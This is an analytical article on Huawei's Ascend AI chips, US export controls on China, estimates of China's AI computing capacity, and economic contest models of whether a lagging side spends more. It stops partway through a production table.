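# Huawei Ascend and China's drive for domestic AI chips: spending more from behind

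## AI accelerators, export controls and where China stands

Ascend is a line of AI processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, and China's main alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's chips account for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of these chips Chinese companies may buy. It has also restricted the machines and memory that Chinese firms would need to make chips as good. China has responded by making more of its own weaker chips and wiring them together in very large numbers. More recently, it has turned away some Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to allow.

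### How an AI accelerator works

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the vast number of multiplications and additions, many of them simultaneous, needed to train or run an AI model. "Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package, which may hold several dies. Inside the package, a logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, stores the model's numbers and delivers them fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Both sit on an interposer, usually another slice of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them. Joining these parts, known as packaging, is itself a difficult manufacturing step.

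How much arithmetic a logic die can do depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Nodes have labels such as "7 nanometre" or "3 nanometre", and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's prospects up to 2030, estimates that the best process in mass production in China fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million. A designer with the poorer process can make the die bigger, but only up to roughly 850 square millimetres. Bigger dies are also more likely to contain defects, which lowers the yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. The designer can also put several dies in one package, as Nvidia does.

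A buyer of AI chips needs fast memory and networking as well as fast arithmetic. A language model answers a question in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, and the speed of the logic die is the limit. In decode, it writes the answer piece by piece, and for every piece the chip has to read through the model's stored numbers again while doing little arithmetic with each. Speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an essay from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares a chip with fast logic and slow memory to a skilled chef whose only route to the pantry is a narrow hallway. Training also requires a fast network, because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every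 step and sit idle if the network is slow.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Because AI chips vary so much in performance, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, is rated at 1,000 trillion, so one 950DT equals about 0.51 H100s, and a million would equal about 505,000.

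The unit counts only a chip's rated arithmetic speed, which can be very misleading. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet it has so much memory bandwidth that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* considers it arguably the better of the two for running finished models. Huawei's Ascend 910C, at about 0.77, looks five times as strong as the H20, but ChinaTalk's essay on unequal compute ranks it slightly below the H20 for training. The essay gives no measurements to support that ranking, so it is best treated as informed opinion, but there are good reasons to suspect that the 910C's real performance falls well short of its rating. CANN, the software layer for programming Huawei's chips, is years behind Nvidia's mature equivalent, CUDA, and poor software leaves more of a chip's rated speed unused.

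H100-equivalents can also understate China's capacity. The 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but roughly the same memory bandwidth, so for decode it should be worth more than 0.51 H100-equivalents. The choice of measure is also starting to matter more. A November 2026 analysis in the collection Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when memory and links between chips are included, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone. Almost every published estimate still uses H100-equivalents, which are good for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

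### The Chinese companies

Huawei designs chips but relies on others to make them. Most designers, including Nvidia, use the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei cannot lawfully do so because of American export controls. The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, and in 2020 extended the controls to any firm worldwide that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. Huawei now gets its logic dies increasingly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. For memory, it is turning to CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity.

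Several smaller designers compete with Huawei for the same customers and the same scarce memory. By ChinaTalk's count, Alibaba's T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips by early 2026, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. Enflame and Moore Threads had shipped about 80,000 and 25,000 by the middle of 2025. Most of these chips are weak. T-Head's 470,000 have the computing power of only about 70,000 H100s. Huawei's chips account for more than three quarters of the computing power that Chinese designers have produced.

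### US controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, along with the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, because link speed was one of the rule's criteria. A year later the bureau restricted those chips too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the new test was based on a chip's total processing performance and how densely that performance was packed. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits and sold about 1.5 million of them to China.

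The controls on chipmaking machines may have done more lasting damage. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the equipment. Without it, SMIC has to pass each wafer through older machines several times, which is slower and costs more. Washington negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their rules closer to its own. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

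In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to HBM and packaging equipment, and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List. Chinese firms had expected this and stockpiled foreign memory, but those stocks are limited. In January 2025 the United States tightened its rules on the contract manufacture of advanced chips, which according to Caixin Global (2025) covered those made on 16-nanometre processes or better. It also introduced a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that month, which the Trump administration soon withdrew.

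After that, American policy on finished chips moved back and forth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. The government reversed course in the summer, and in August it approved the H20 on condition that the US Treasury received 15 per cent of the proceeds. On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a fee that the law firm Pillsbury gives as 25 per cent.

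The Bureau of Industry and Security formalized that permission in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for a chip of this class. They now judge each application on its merits, as long as the chip stays below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Six weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to a Commerce Department official's testimony to Congress, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export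 Enforcer Says* (2026). American paperwork and Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in were both obstacles.

The loosening applied only to finished chips. China is allowed to buy good American chips under some conditions, but the United States and its allies still control exports of the lithography machines and HBM needed to make them.

### The size of the gap

No official figure exists for China's AI computing power. For the most complete public estimate, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies obtain through every channel, including those they rent in other countries. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

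| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports, mostly from Nvidia | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The firmest figures are those for legal imports and domestic chips, which rest largely on company reports. However, many of Huawei's "domestic" chips to date contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Rented computing power, which a US rule of November 2026 addresses, is the largest item and the least certain. Zakaria also did not deduct chips that have worn out.

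In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated the total by working out how many chips China's AI systems, from chatbots to surveillance, would need for the work they do. Running models required about 431,000 H100-equivalents and training another 128,000, roughly 558,000 together. Corvino then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed or in reserve. That implies a fleet of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's estimate. The match depends on the assumed share, and nobody outside China knows the true one. The answer would have been 1.9 million with 30 per cent of the fleet in use and 5.6 million with 10 per cent.

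Estimates of smuggling vary more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines evidence on chips missing from legitimate supply chains and on the grey market inside China to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its count of smuggled chips is close to ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing power is higher, mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of them were Nvidia's newest and strongest. Using its figure in ChinaTalk's sum would raise China's total to about 3 million H100-equivalents, well inside the existing range.

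Even on the generous count, China is a long way behind. By late 2025 the leading chip designers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the 2.8 million counted for China is 14 per cent of that. Without the rented chips, the share falls to about 9 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure, estimating separately from customs records that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The gap between individual sites is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips and holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

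The gap is not closing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and Huawei's output in 2026 to amount to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. China has nonetheless put more money into its own expensive and inferior production. Buying whatever Nvidia chips Washington allows and renting more abroad would be cheaper, but China has made some of these options harder for its companies to use. Why does a country this far behind spend more rather than less?

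## When the side that is behind gives up and when it spends more

Economists who study contests would have predicted that China would spend less because it is behind. A contest is a game in which rivals spend resources they can't get back, each hoping to win a prize. Examples include lobbying campaigns, patent races and arms races. A contestant is behind, or a laggard, if it has higher costs or its rival has a head start. In most models, a laggard spends less than it would in an even match and may give up altogether, which economists call the discouragement effect. The effect follows from the mathematics of fairly simple games, which also shows what would have to change for a laggard to spend more.

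### When the higher effort always wins

The simplest of these games is the all-pay auction. Two players each choose how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice. Whoever makes more effort wins the whole prize, and neither player gets their effort back. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used a contest of this kind to explain why so few groups lobby for a valuable political favour, and why they spend so little compared with what it is worth. Contenders who value the favour less tend to stay out. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, later described all the game's equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

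Suppose both players value the prize at v, and a unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard k, where k is greater than 1. If the laggard makes effort y, its expected gain is v times its chance of winning, minus ky. Dividing by k gives v/k times its chance of winning, minus y, and does not change which effort is best. The laggard therefore acts like a player who has the leader's unit cost but values the prize at only v/k. Baye and colleagues point out this equivalence, so their results for unequal valuations also hold for unequal costs.

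Neither player can settle on one fixed effort. If the leader did, the laggard would either slightly exceed it or, if that cost too much, make no effort, and then the leader could have won with far less. In equilibrium both randomize over a range of efforts that all yield the same expected gain. Each unit of effort costs the laggard k and the prize is worth v, so the laggard never goes above v/k, and the leader has no reason to either. For the laggard to be indifferent within that range, an extra unit must raise its chance of winning by k/v, which happens if the leader's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and v/k. An extra unit costs the leader only 1, so it has to raise the leader's chance by only 1/v. Over a range of length v/k, those increments add up to 1/k. The remaining probability, 1 − 1/k, is the chance that the laggard makes no effort.

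The laggard competes with probability 1/k. When it does, its effort has the same distribution as the leader's, so it wins half the time, and its overall chance of winning is 1/(2k). The leader's effort averages v/(2k), the midpoint of its range. The laggard's average effort is smaller by a factor of k, but each unit costs it k times as much, so both spend v/(2k) on average.

If k is 3.4, the laggard stays out 71 per cent of the time and wins 15 per cent of the time. That value is a rough estimate of how many times more China pays for computing power from its own chips than from the best alternative (explained later, with the cost premium). Each side spends 0.15v on average, compared with 0.5v in an even match. The laggard's average winnings only just cover its spending, while the leader expects to come out 0.71v ahead. The probabilities are better read as how sure each side can be about the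 other than as governments choosing at random.

A head start makes the laggard more likely to give up. Suppose the leader begins with h units of effort already in hand. The laggard must exceed h to have any chance of winning, and the most effort it will ever make is v/k. If v/k is no greater than h, the laggard gives up and the leader wins without adding anything. At equal costs (k = 1), this requires a head start worth the whole prize, but at k = 3.4, 29 per cent of the prize is enough. With a smaller head start, the laggard stays out with probability 1 − 1/k + h/v. At k = 3.4, a head start worth a tenth of the prize raises that probability from 71 to 81 per cent.

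### When effort only improves the odds

In the all-pay auction the slightest edge decides everything, which is a harsh assumption for a rivalry as uncertain as the one over AI. Chance matters more in the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each player's probability of winning is its share of the total effort, as if effort bought tickets in a raffle. The leader makes effort x at a cost of 1 per unit, the laggard makes effort y at a cost of k, and each adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

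- for the leader, vy/(x + y)² = 1
- for the laggard, vx/(x + y)² = k

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x = ky. Substituting that into the first gives y = v/(1 + k)². The laggard makes 1/k as much effort as the leader but pays k times as much per unit, so again both spend the same amount, vk/(1 + k)². The laggard wins with probability 1/(1 + k).

| Laggard's unit cost (k) | All-pay auction: laggard's chance | All-pay auction: each side's spending | Lottery contest: laggard's chance | Lottery contest: each side's spending |
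|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500v | 50% | 0.250v |
| 2 | 25% | 0.250v | 33% | 0.222v |
| 3.4 | 15% | 0.147v | 23% | 0.176v |
| 5 | 10% | 0.100v | 17% | 0.139v |

As k rises from 1 to 3.4, the laggard's spending falls by 71 per cent in the all-pay auction but by only 30 per cent in the lottery contest. Luck weakens the discouragement effect but does not reverse it.

The figures in the table allow for the fact that the leader eases off as the laggard weakens. To see what higher costs do on their own, hold the leader's effort fixed at x. The laggard's condition then gives x + y = √(vx/k), so its effort y falls whenever k rises. Its spending, ky, equals √(kvx) − kx. For a small rise in k, that spending changes at the rate ½√(vx/k) − x, which is the same as (y − x)/2. This is negative whenever y is less than x, in other words whenever the laggard's chance of winning is below one half. Higher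 unit costs thus reduce both the effort and the spending of any contestant who is more likely to lose than to win. (A favourite whose costs rise does spend more, because it cuts its effort by proportionately less than the cost has gone up.)

A laggard with k = 2, for instance, spends 0.222v in equilibrium. If its unit cost rises to 3.4 and the leader's effort stays the same, its best outlay falls to 0.114v and its chance of winning to 13 per cent. A laggard with a less than even chance of winning also makes less effort when the leader makes more. In the all-pay auction, a laggard whose costs rise while the leader plays as before does best to quit.

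So if these games describe China's situation, neither more expensive chips nor a faster American build-up gives it a reason to spend more. Rising spending by the side that is behind would need another explanation.

### What could make a laggard spend more

Spending in both games is proportional to the prize, v, so a laggard whose position worsens may still spend more if the prize grows fast enough. If k went from 2 to 3.4, the prize would have to grow by 70 per cent to keep the laggard's spending unchanged in the all-pay auction and by about 27 per cent in the lottery contest. The effect is much stronger if only the laggard comes to value the prize more. Until the laggard is no longer the weaker player, its average spending in the all-pay auction then rises with the square of its valuation, so doubling the valuation quadruples spending. There is reason to think prizes between states can be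 very large. Koubi (1999) notes in *Military Technology Races* that innovations in arms can shift the international distribution of power, and gives the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme of the 1980s as an example. If it had worked, it might have devalued much of the Soviet nuclear force. Losing such a race means giving up something a state already has, and the fear of that loss raises the stakes just as a bigger reward would.

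A prize for coming second can explain why the side that is behind spends more, but only if effort can win or lose that prize, for example because there are other contestants to beat. If the loser receives w whatever it does, only the difference v − w is at stake, and in the all-pay auction each side's spending falls to (v − w)/(2k). According to *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions*, when several players compete for one prize, only a player who values it more than everyone else can expect a profit, but when there are several identical prizes, some weaker players can expect a profit too. The paper is about contests with a fixed number of prizes, but the reasoning carries over to a reward for reaching a useful standard. A Chinese AI industry that worked well without being the best in the world would be a reward of that kind, because China would have to build the industry to benefit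 from it.

Effort may also lower the cost of later effort. A factory that makes a difficult chip in quantity tends to get better at making it, so today's expensive chips are partly an investment in cheaper ones later. The value of that improvement depends on the type of contest. In the lottery contest the laggard's expected net gain is v/(1 + k)², which is 0.052v at k = 3.4 and 0.111v at k = 2. A laggard that could lower k from 3.4 to 2 before the next contest would therefore pay up to 0.059v to do so. In the all-pay auction the same improvement is worth nothing unless it lets the laggard overtake its rival, because a laggard only breaks even. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) studies contests in which effort changes the value of the prize itself, and finds that a player with higher costs sometimes ends up with the larger payoff. In some settings a contestant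 might even choose an inefficient technology on purpose.

In the older models of research races, the follower usually invests less than the leader, because a competitor's effort rises as it nears the finishing line and the leader is nearer. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found this in a two-stage patent race, where both firms invest more if the follower catches up. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, reached the same result for states racing to build a weapon. The most developed account of a follower that works harder than the leader concerns knowledge that accumulates.

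*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) replaces the stages with a stock of knowledge. Two firms with equal costs try to make the same discovery. A firm's knowledge, z, grows with its current effort, u, and decays over time. Its chance of making the discovery at any moment is λu + γz^ψ, so its past work keeps helping it. A firm with a lot of knowledge can therefore invest less, which Doraszelski calls the pure knowledge effect, and the follower invests more than the leader. But if knowledge has increasing returns (ψ above 1), a follower that knows very little invests less than the leader at first, and works harder only once it has built up enough knowledge.

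Doraszelski's results are more mixed on whether a follower spends more when the leader pulls further ahead, which is a separate question from whether it outspends the leader. When only past effort counts, the follower always cuts back as its rival's knowledge grows. When current effort also counts, a follower with enough knowledge of its own invests more, because the rival's advance brings the likely end of the race closer and the follower would have to sustain the higher spending only briefly. The response also depends on the size of the prize. In one version of the model, firms spent less when a rival advanced if the prize was a tenth of its standard value, and more if it was ten times that value. But Doraszelski's firms differ only in their starting knowledge, while China's chipmakers also have higher unit costs, and the model doesn't show whether the results would hold with that added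 difference.

A leader's progress can also help the follower directly. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that the lottery contest rules this out by construction, because extra effort by the player who is ahead always makes the trailing player's next unit of effort less effective. They call this suppression. In their alternative, a player who makes effort x against a rival's y wins with probability ½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy), kept between 0 and 1. There is suppression if a is positive, but if a is negative, extra effort by the player ahead makes the trailing player's effort more effective, which they call empowerment. Their example is research that leaks through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs. The model is static and doesn't cover the phases of a race, but it raises the question of how much the leader's progress in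 AI chips helps the follower. American export controls are meant to keep the technology from spreading, and a follower that can still copy much of what the leader does has less reason to give up.

Finally, a laggard may gamble. When only the winner gets anything, losing narrowly is no better than losing badly. Suppose a laggard needs ten steps to catch up. A safe project is certain to yield five, while a risky one has a one in four chance of yielding ten and otherwise yields nothing. The risky project is worse on average, but only it can close the gap. Andrews, in *Two Ways to the Top*, finds that making such "crazy" innovation cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large and lowers it when the gap is small. States can gamble with safety as well as money. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model countries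 that trade off the safety of a dangerous military technology against their performance in the race to deploy it.

These explanations imply different purchases. A larger prize is a reason to get more computing power as cheaply as possible, which for China would often mean buying or renting Nvidia chips. It does not by itself explain why a government would pay more for domestic chips when better ones are available. That requires another reason, such as learning by making chips or fear that the foreign supply will stop.

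### Long contests and laboratory contests

A side that falls far behind in a long technological rivalry may in practice give up well before it has lost, even though its luck could still turn. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models a tug-of-war, a series of battles that ends when one player has won N more of them than the other. Each win increases the winner's incentive to fight the next battle relative to the loser's, so leads tend to grow. The paper proves that once a lead is large enough, the leader is almost certain to win the whole contest, however far away the finish is. Even in a contest of unlimited length, total effort stays below a fixed fraction of the prize. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (2025) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of tug-of-war. When one player is far ahead, both stake little, but the trailing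 player stakes much less.

The laggard's decision to give up depends on leads lasting. Deng and colleagues compared the tug-of-war with a contest in which a player must win K battles in a row, so a single defeat wipes out a lead. As K grows very large, a player with any given number of consecutive wins has only about an even chance of winning the contest. The laggard keeps fighting, and total effort comes close to the value of the prize. Occasional shocks that reopen the competition have the same effect, and Deng and colleagues give the example of Kodak losing photography to digital cameras. They also cite earlier work by Gelder in which a player who falls behind may far outperform the leader if losing carries a severe penalty. Chipmaking looks closer to the tug-of-war, since experience with one generation of machines helps with the next. A laggard that expected a change of technology to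 make that experience less valuable would have more reason to keep competing.

Theorems about contests assume that players calculate perfectly. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) tested how people behave, using 180 students at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. Pairs of students with equal costs bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams. The higher total won, and both students paid their full bids. Between the stages, each student learned the other's exact first bid, whether it passed a threshold, or only who was ahead. Everyone played five practice rounds and then 20 rounds against changing opponents. The first bids created head starts for the second stage, so the theory predicted that each student would add nothing with a probability equal to the gap between the first bids divided by the prize.

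Laggards gave up more often when they were further behind, but the rate rose less steeply than predicted. Among laggards who knew the exact gap and had not yet spent anything, the estimates imply that about 18 per cent quit when there was no gap, compared with a prediction of zero. At a gap of half the prize, about 48 per cent quit, close to the predicted 50. At a gap equal to the whole prize, about 56 per cent quit, although the prediction was that all of them would, because winning would have cost them at least as much as the prize. Laggards' average second bid appears to rise slightly with small gaps and then fall with larger ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish the rise.

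At a given gap, each extra dirham that a laggard bid in the first stage was also associated with about half a dirham more in the second. For leaders, the increase was close to zero. Under the theory, money that can't be recovered should not affect later bids, and Goel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of the sunk-cost fallacy. But the students chose their own first bids, so some of the pattern may only show that keen bidders bid high in both stages. The researchers also added their hypotheses about discouragement after registering the study's design. The gap and past bids together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how much laggards bid.

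Another experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave results closer to the older theory. Tied players made the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least. But players invested significantly more after rounds in which they benefited from spillovers, as one would expect if a leader's progress can help a follower.

Firms that fall behind sometimes try to catch up. Doraszelski cites several empirical studies of this and gives the example of Intel, which promised a matching processor within about a year when, in 2000, the small company Transmeta released a chip that used much less power. But Intel was a giant that trailed on one feature, and the laboratory subjects all had equal costs. None of this evidence concerns a contestant that pays several times as much as its rival for every unit of effort, year after year. The discouragement effect is a good default expectation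 for such a contestant, though it has enough exceptions that a departure from it would be informative but not unheard of.

### A test for escalation

Escalation is a laggard's decision to raise its effort after its position has worsened. A case has to meet three conditions to count.

The side that is behind is escalating only if it puts in more effort after the setback than it did before. A follower that outspends the leader while cutting back, as some do in Doraszelski's model, is not escalating. Spending alone can mislead, because a company that pays twice as much for the same number of chips gets no more computing power. Output and installed capacity are better evidence, with spending as a check.

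The rise in spending must also have been a choice. When the US government refuses a licence for an Nvidia chip and a Chinese company buys an Ascend chip to do the same job, the company is replacing a chip it can no longer get. If it then builds more total capacity than it had planned before the refusal, it has chosen to add the extra capacity.

Finally, the cost must have been avoidable, meaning that someone turned down a cheaper option at the time, such as importing chips legally, renting them abroad or running a smaller programme. Only the part of the cost that could still be avoided counts. Finishing a factory that is already nine tenths built may be sensible even if the side that is behind regrets starting it.

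In China, whoever chooses the chips is often not the one paying for them. If officials order a company to buy domestic chips and its engineers would prefer Nvidia's, that preference is evidence that a better option existed and the state turned it down.

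## The Ascend line: making more of a weaker chip

By the best outside estimate, Huawei will nearly double its production of Ascend chips between 2025 and 2026, although US controls have closed its main routes to foreign dies and memory. The increase is less of an escalation than it appears, because many of the 2026 chips contain parts that Huawei bought before those routes closed, and half use a slower kind of memory.

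### From the 910B to the 960

The 910B has one logic die and 64 GB of memory. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The 910C, which became the main Ascend chip in 2025, has two dies in one package and twice the memory. Huawei rates a system of 384 910C chips at 300 quadrillion operations per second, or 0.78 quadrillion per chip, so a 910B should perform about half as many as a 910C.

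Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the next Ascend chips in a keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). He promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The 950 comes in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, with the same logic dies but different memory. The 960DT will have more than twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

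| Chip | Logic dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed (quadrillion operations per second) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | two, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 (16-bit) | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | two, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | same dies as the 950PR | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | late 2026 |
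| Ascend 960DT | probably larger or more numerous | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | early 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | one, near the size limit | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2 (8-bit) | 2022 |
| Nvidia B300 | two, near the size limit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 13.5 (4-bit) | 2025 |

A chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so only speeds at the same precision are directly comparable. At 4 bits, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either version of the 950.

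The 950 looks like a step backwards from the 910C, at 0.51 H100-equivalents against 0.77. The comparison is a little unfair, because the H100's rating uses an 8-bit format that the 910C can't work in directly, so Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 at 16 bits. A model that can run on 8-bit numbers should run faster on the 950 than on the 910C. Still, Huawei put 40 per cent less logic silicon into the 950.

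### Smaller dies and a second kind of memory

The likely reason is yield. A single defect usually ruins the die it lands on. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is exp(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. If D were 0.2, for illustration, 26 per cent of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of 400 mm² dies.

The smaller die also leaves room for more dies on each wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has about 70,700 mm² of surface. Ignoring waste at the edge, it holds 106 of the larger dies, of which 28 work, enough for 14 two-die chips. It holds 177 of the smaller ones, of which 79 work, enough for nearly 40 chips. So Huawei gives up 40 per cent of the silicon in each chip and gets 2.8 times as many chips from a wafer. The advantage grows as the process gets worse. It is 2.2 times at 0.1 defects per square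 centimetre and about 6 times at 0.5. (These figures somewhat overstate the losses, because a manufacturer can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.)

Huawei is even shorter of fast memory than of good dies, which explains why the 950 has two versions. The 950PR is for prefill and for the recommendation systems that shopping and video apps use. Slower memory hurts both less than it hurts decode. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably not HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM and look more like LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM in early 2026, when 950PR production was under way. None of this is proof, and CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei.

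Each 950PR used for prefill leaves more of the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which Huawei designed for decode and training. Customers who own both chips can split the work between them, but the 950PR is much less useful for training a large model or generating long answers quickly.

### Where the parts came from

Until 2026 the Ascend was Chinese mainly in its design. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the 910C contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei got the dies by evading US controls. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

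Much of the memory arrived in December 2024, between the announcement of the HBM controls on December 2 and the deadline for full compliance at the end of the month. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks shipped to China by Samsung, 7 million of them in that period. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. Some HBM kept arriving after the deadline, part of it inside non-functional chips that served only to carry it into the country.

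Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight, and about one package in five fails during assembly. The roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 would have used 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei put smuggled memory into some of the 2025 chips, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

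SMIC can easily replace TSMC's dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that its capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced processes was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will rise to 60,000 in 2026. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the dies for a million 950s would take about 2,100 wafers a month, or 3.5 per cent of the 2026 capacity. At 0.5 defects, they would take 12 per cent. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but it could still make dies for many more Ascends than Huawei has memory for.

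No Chinese supplier can yet replace the Korean memory on that scale. At the end of 2025, CXMT was putting about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In negotiations with Washington in 2025, Chinese officials asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or lithography machines. Patel and colleagues reasonably take that as a sign that the shortage was in HBM.

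It is unclear whether CXMT is keeping to the expected schedule. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself but has not named the manufacturer. CXMT's total third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times that of a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity and high prices for DRAM, the general type of memory from which HBM is built, so the increase is weak evidence of progress on HBM.

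### A forecast of decline and an estimate of growth

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall. They estimated that it would make 805,000 chips that year and that its foreign HBM would run out at the end of the year. They expected Chinese factories to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei could have made more than 5 million, by their calculation, if it had all the memory it wanted.

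In 2026, Epoch AI gave a similar estimate for 2025 of 800,000 chips. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. Multiplying the number of each type of chip by its rated speed gives the approximate total computing power.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
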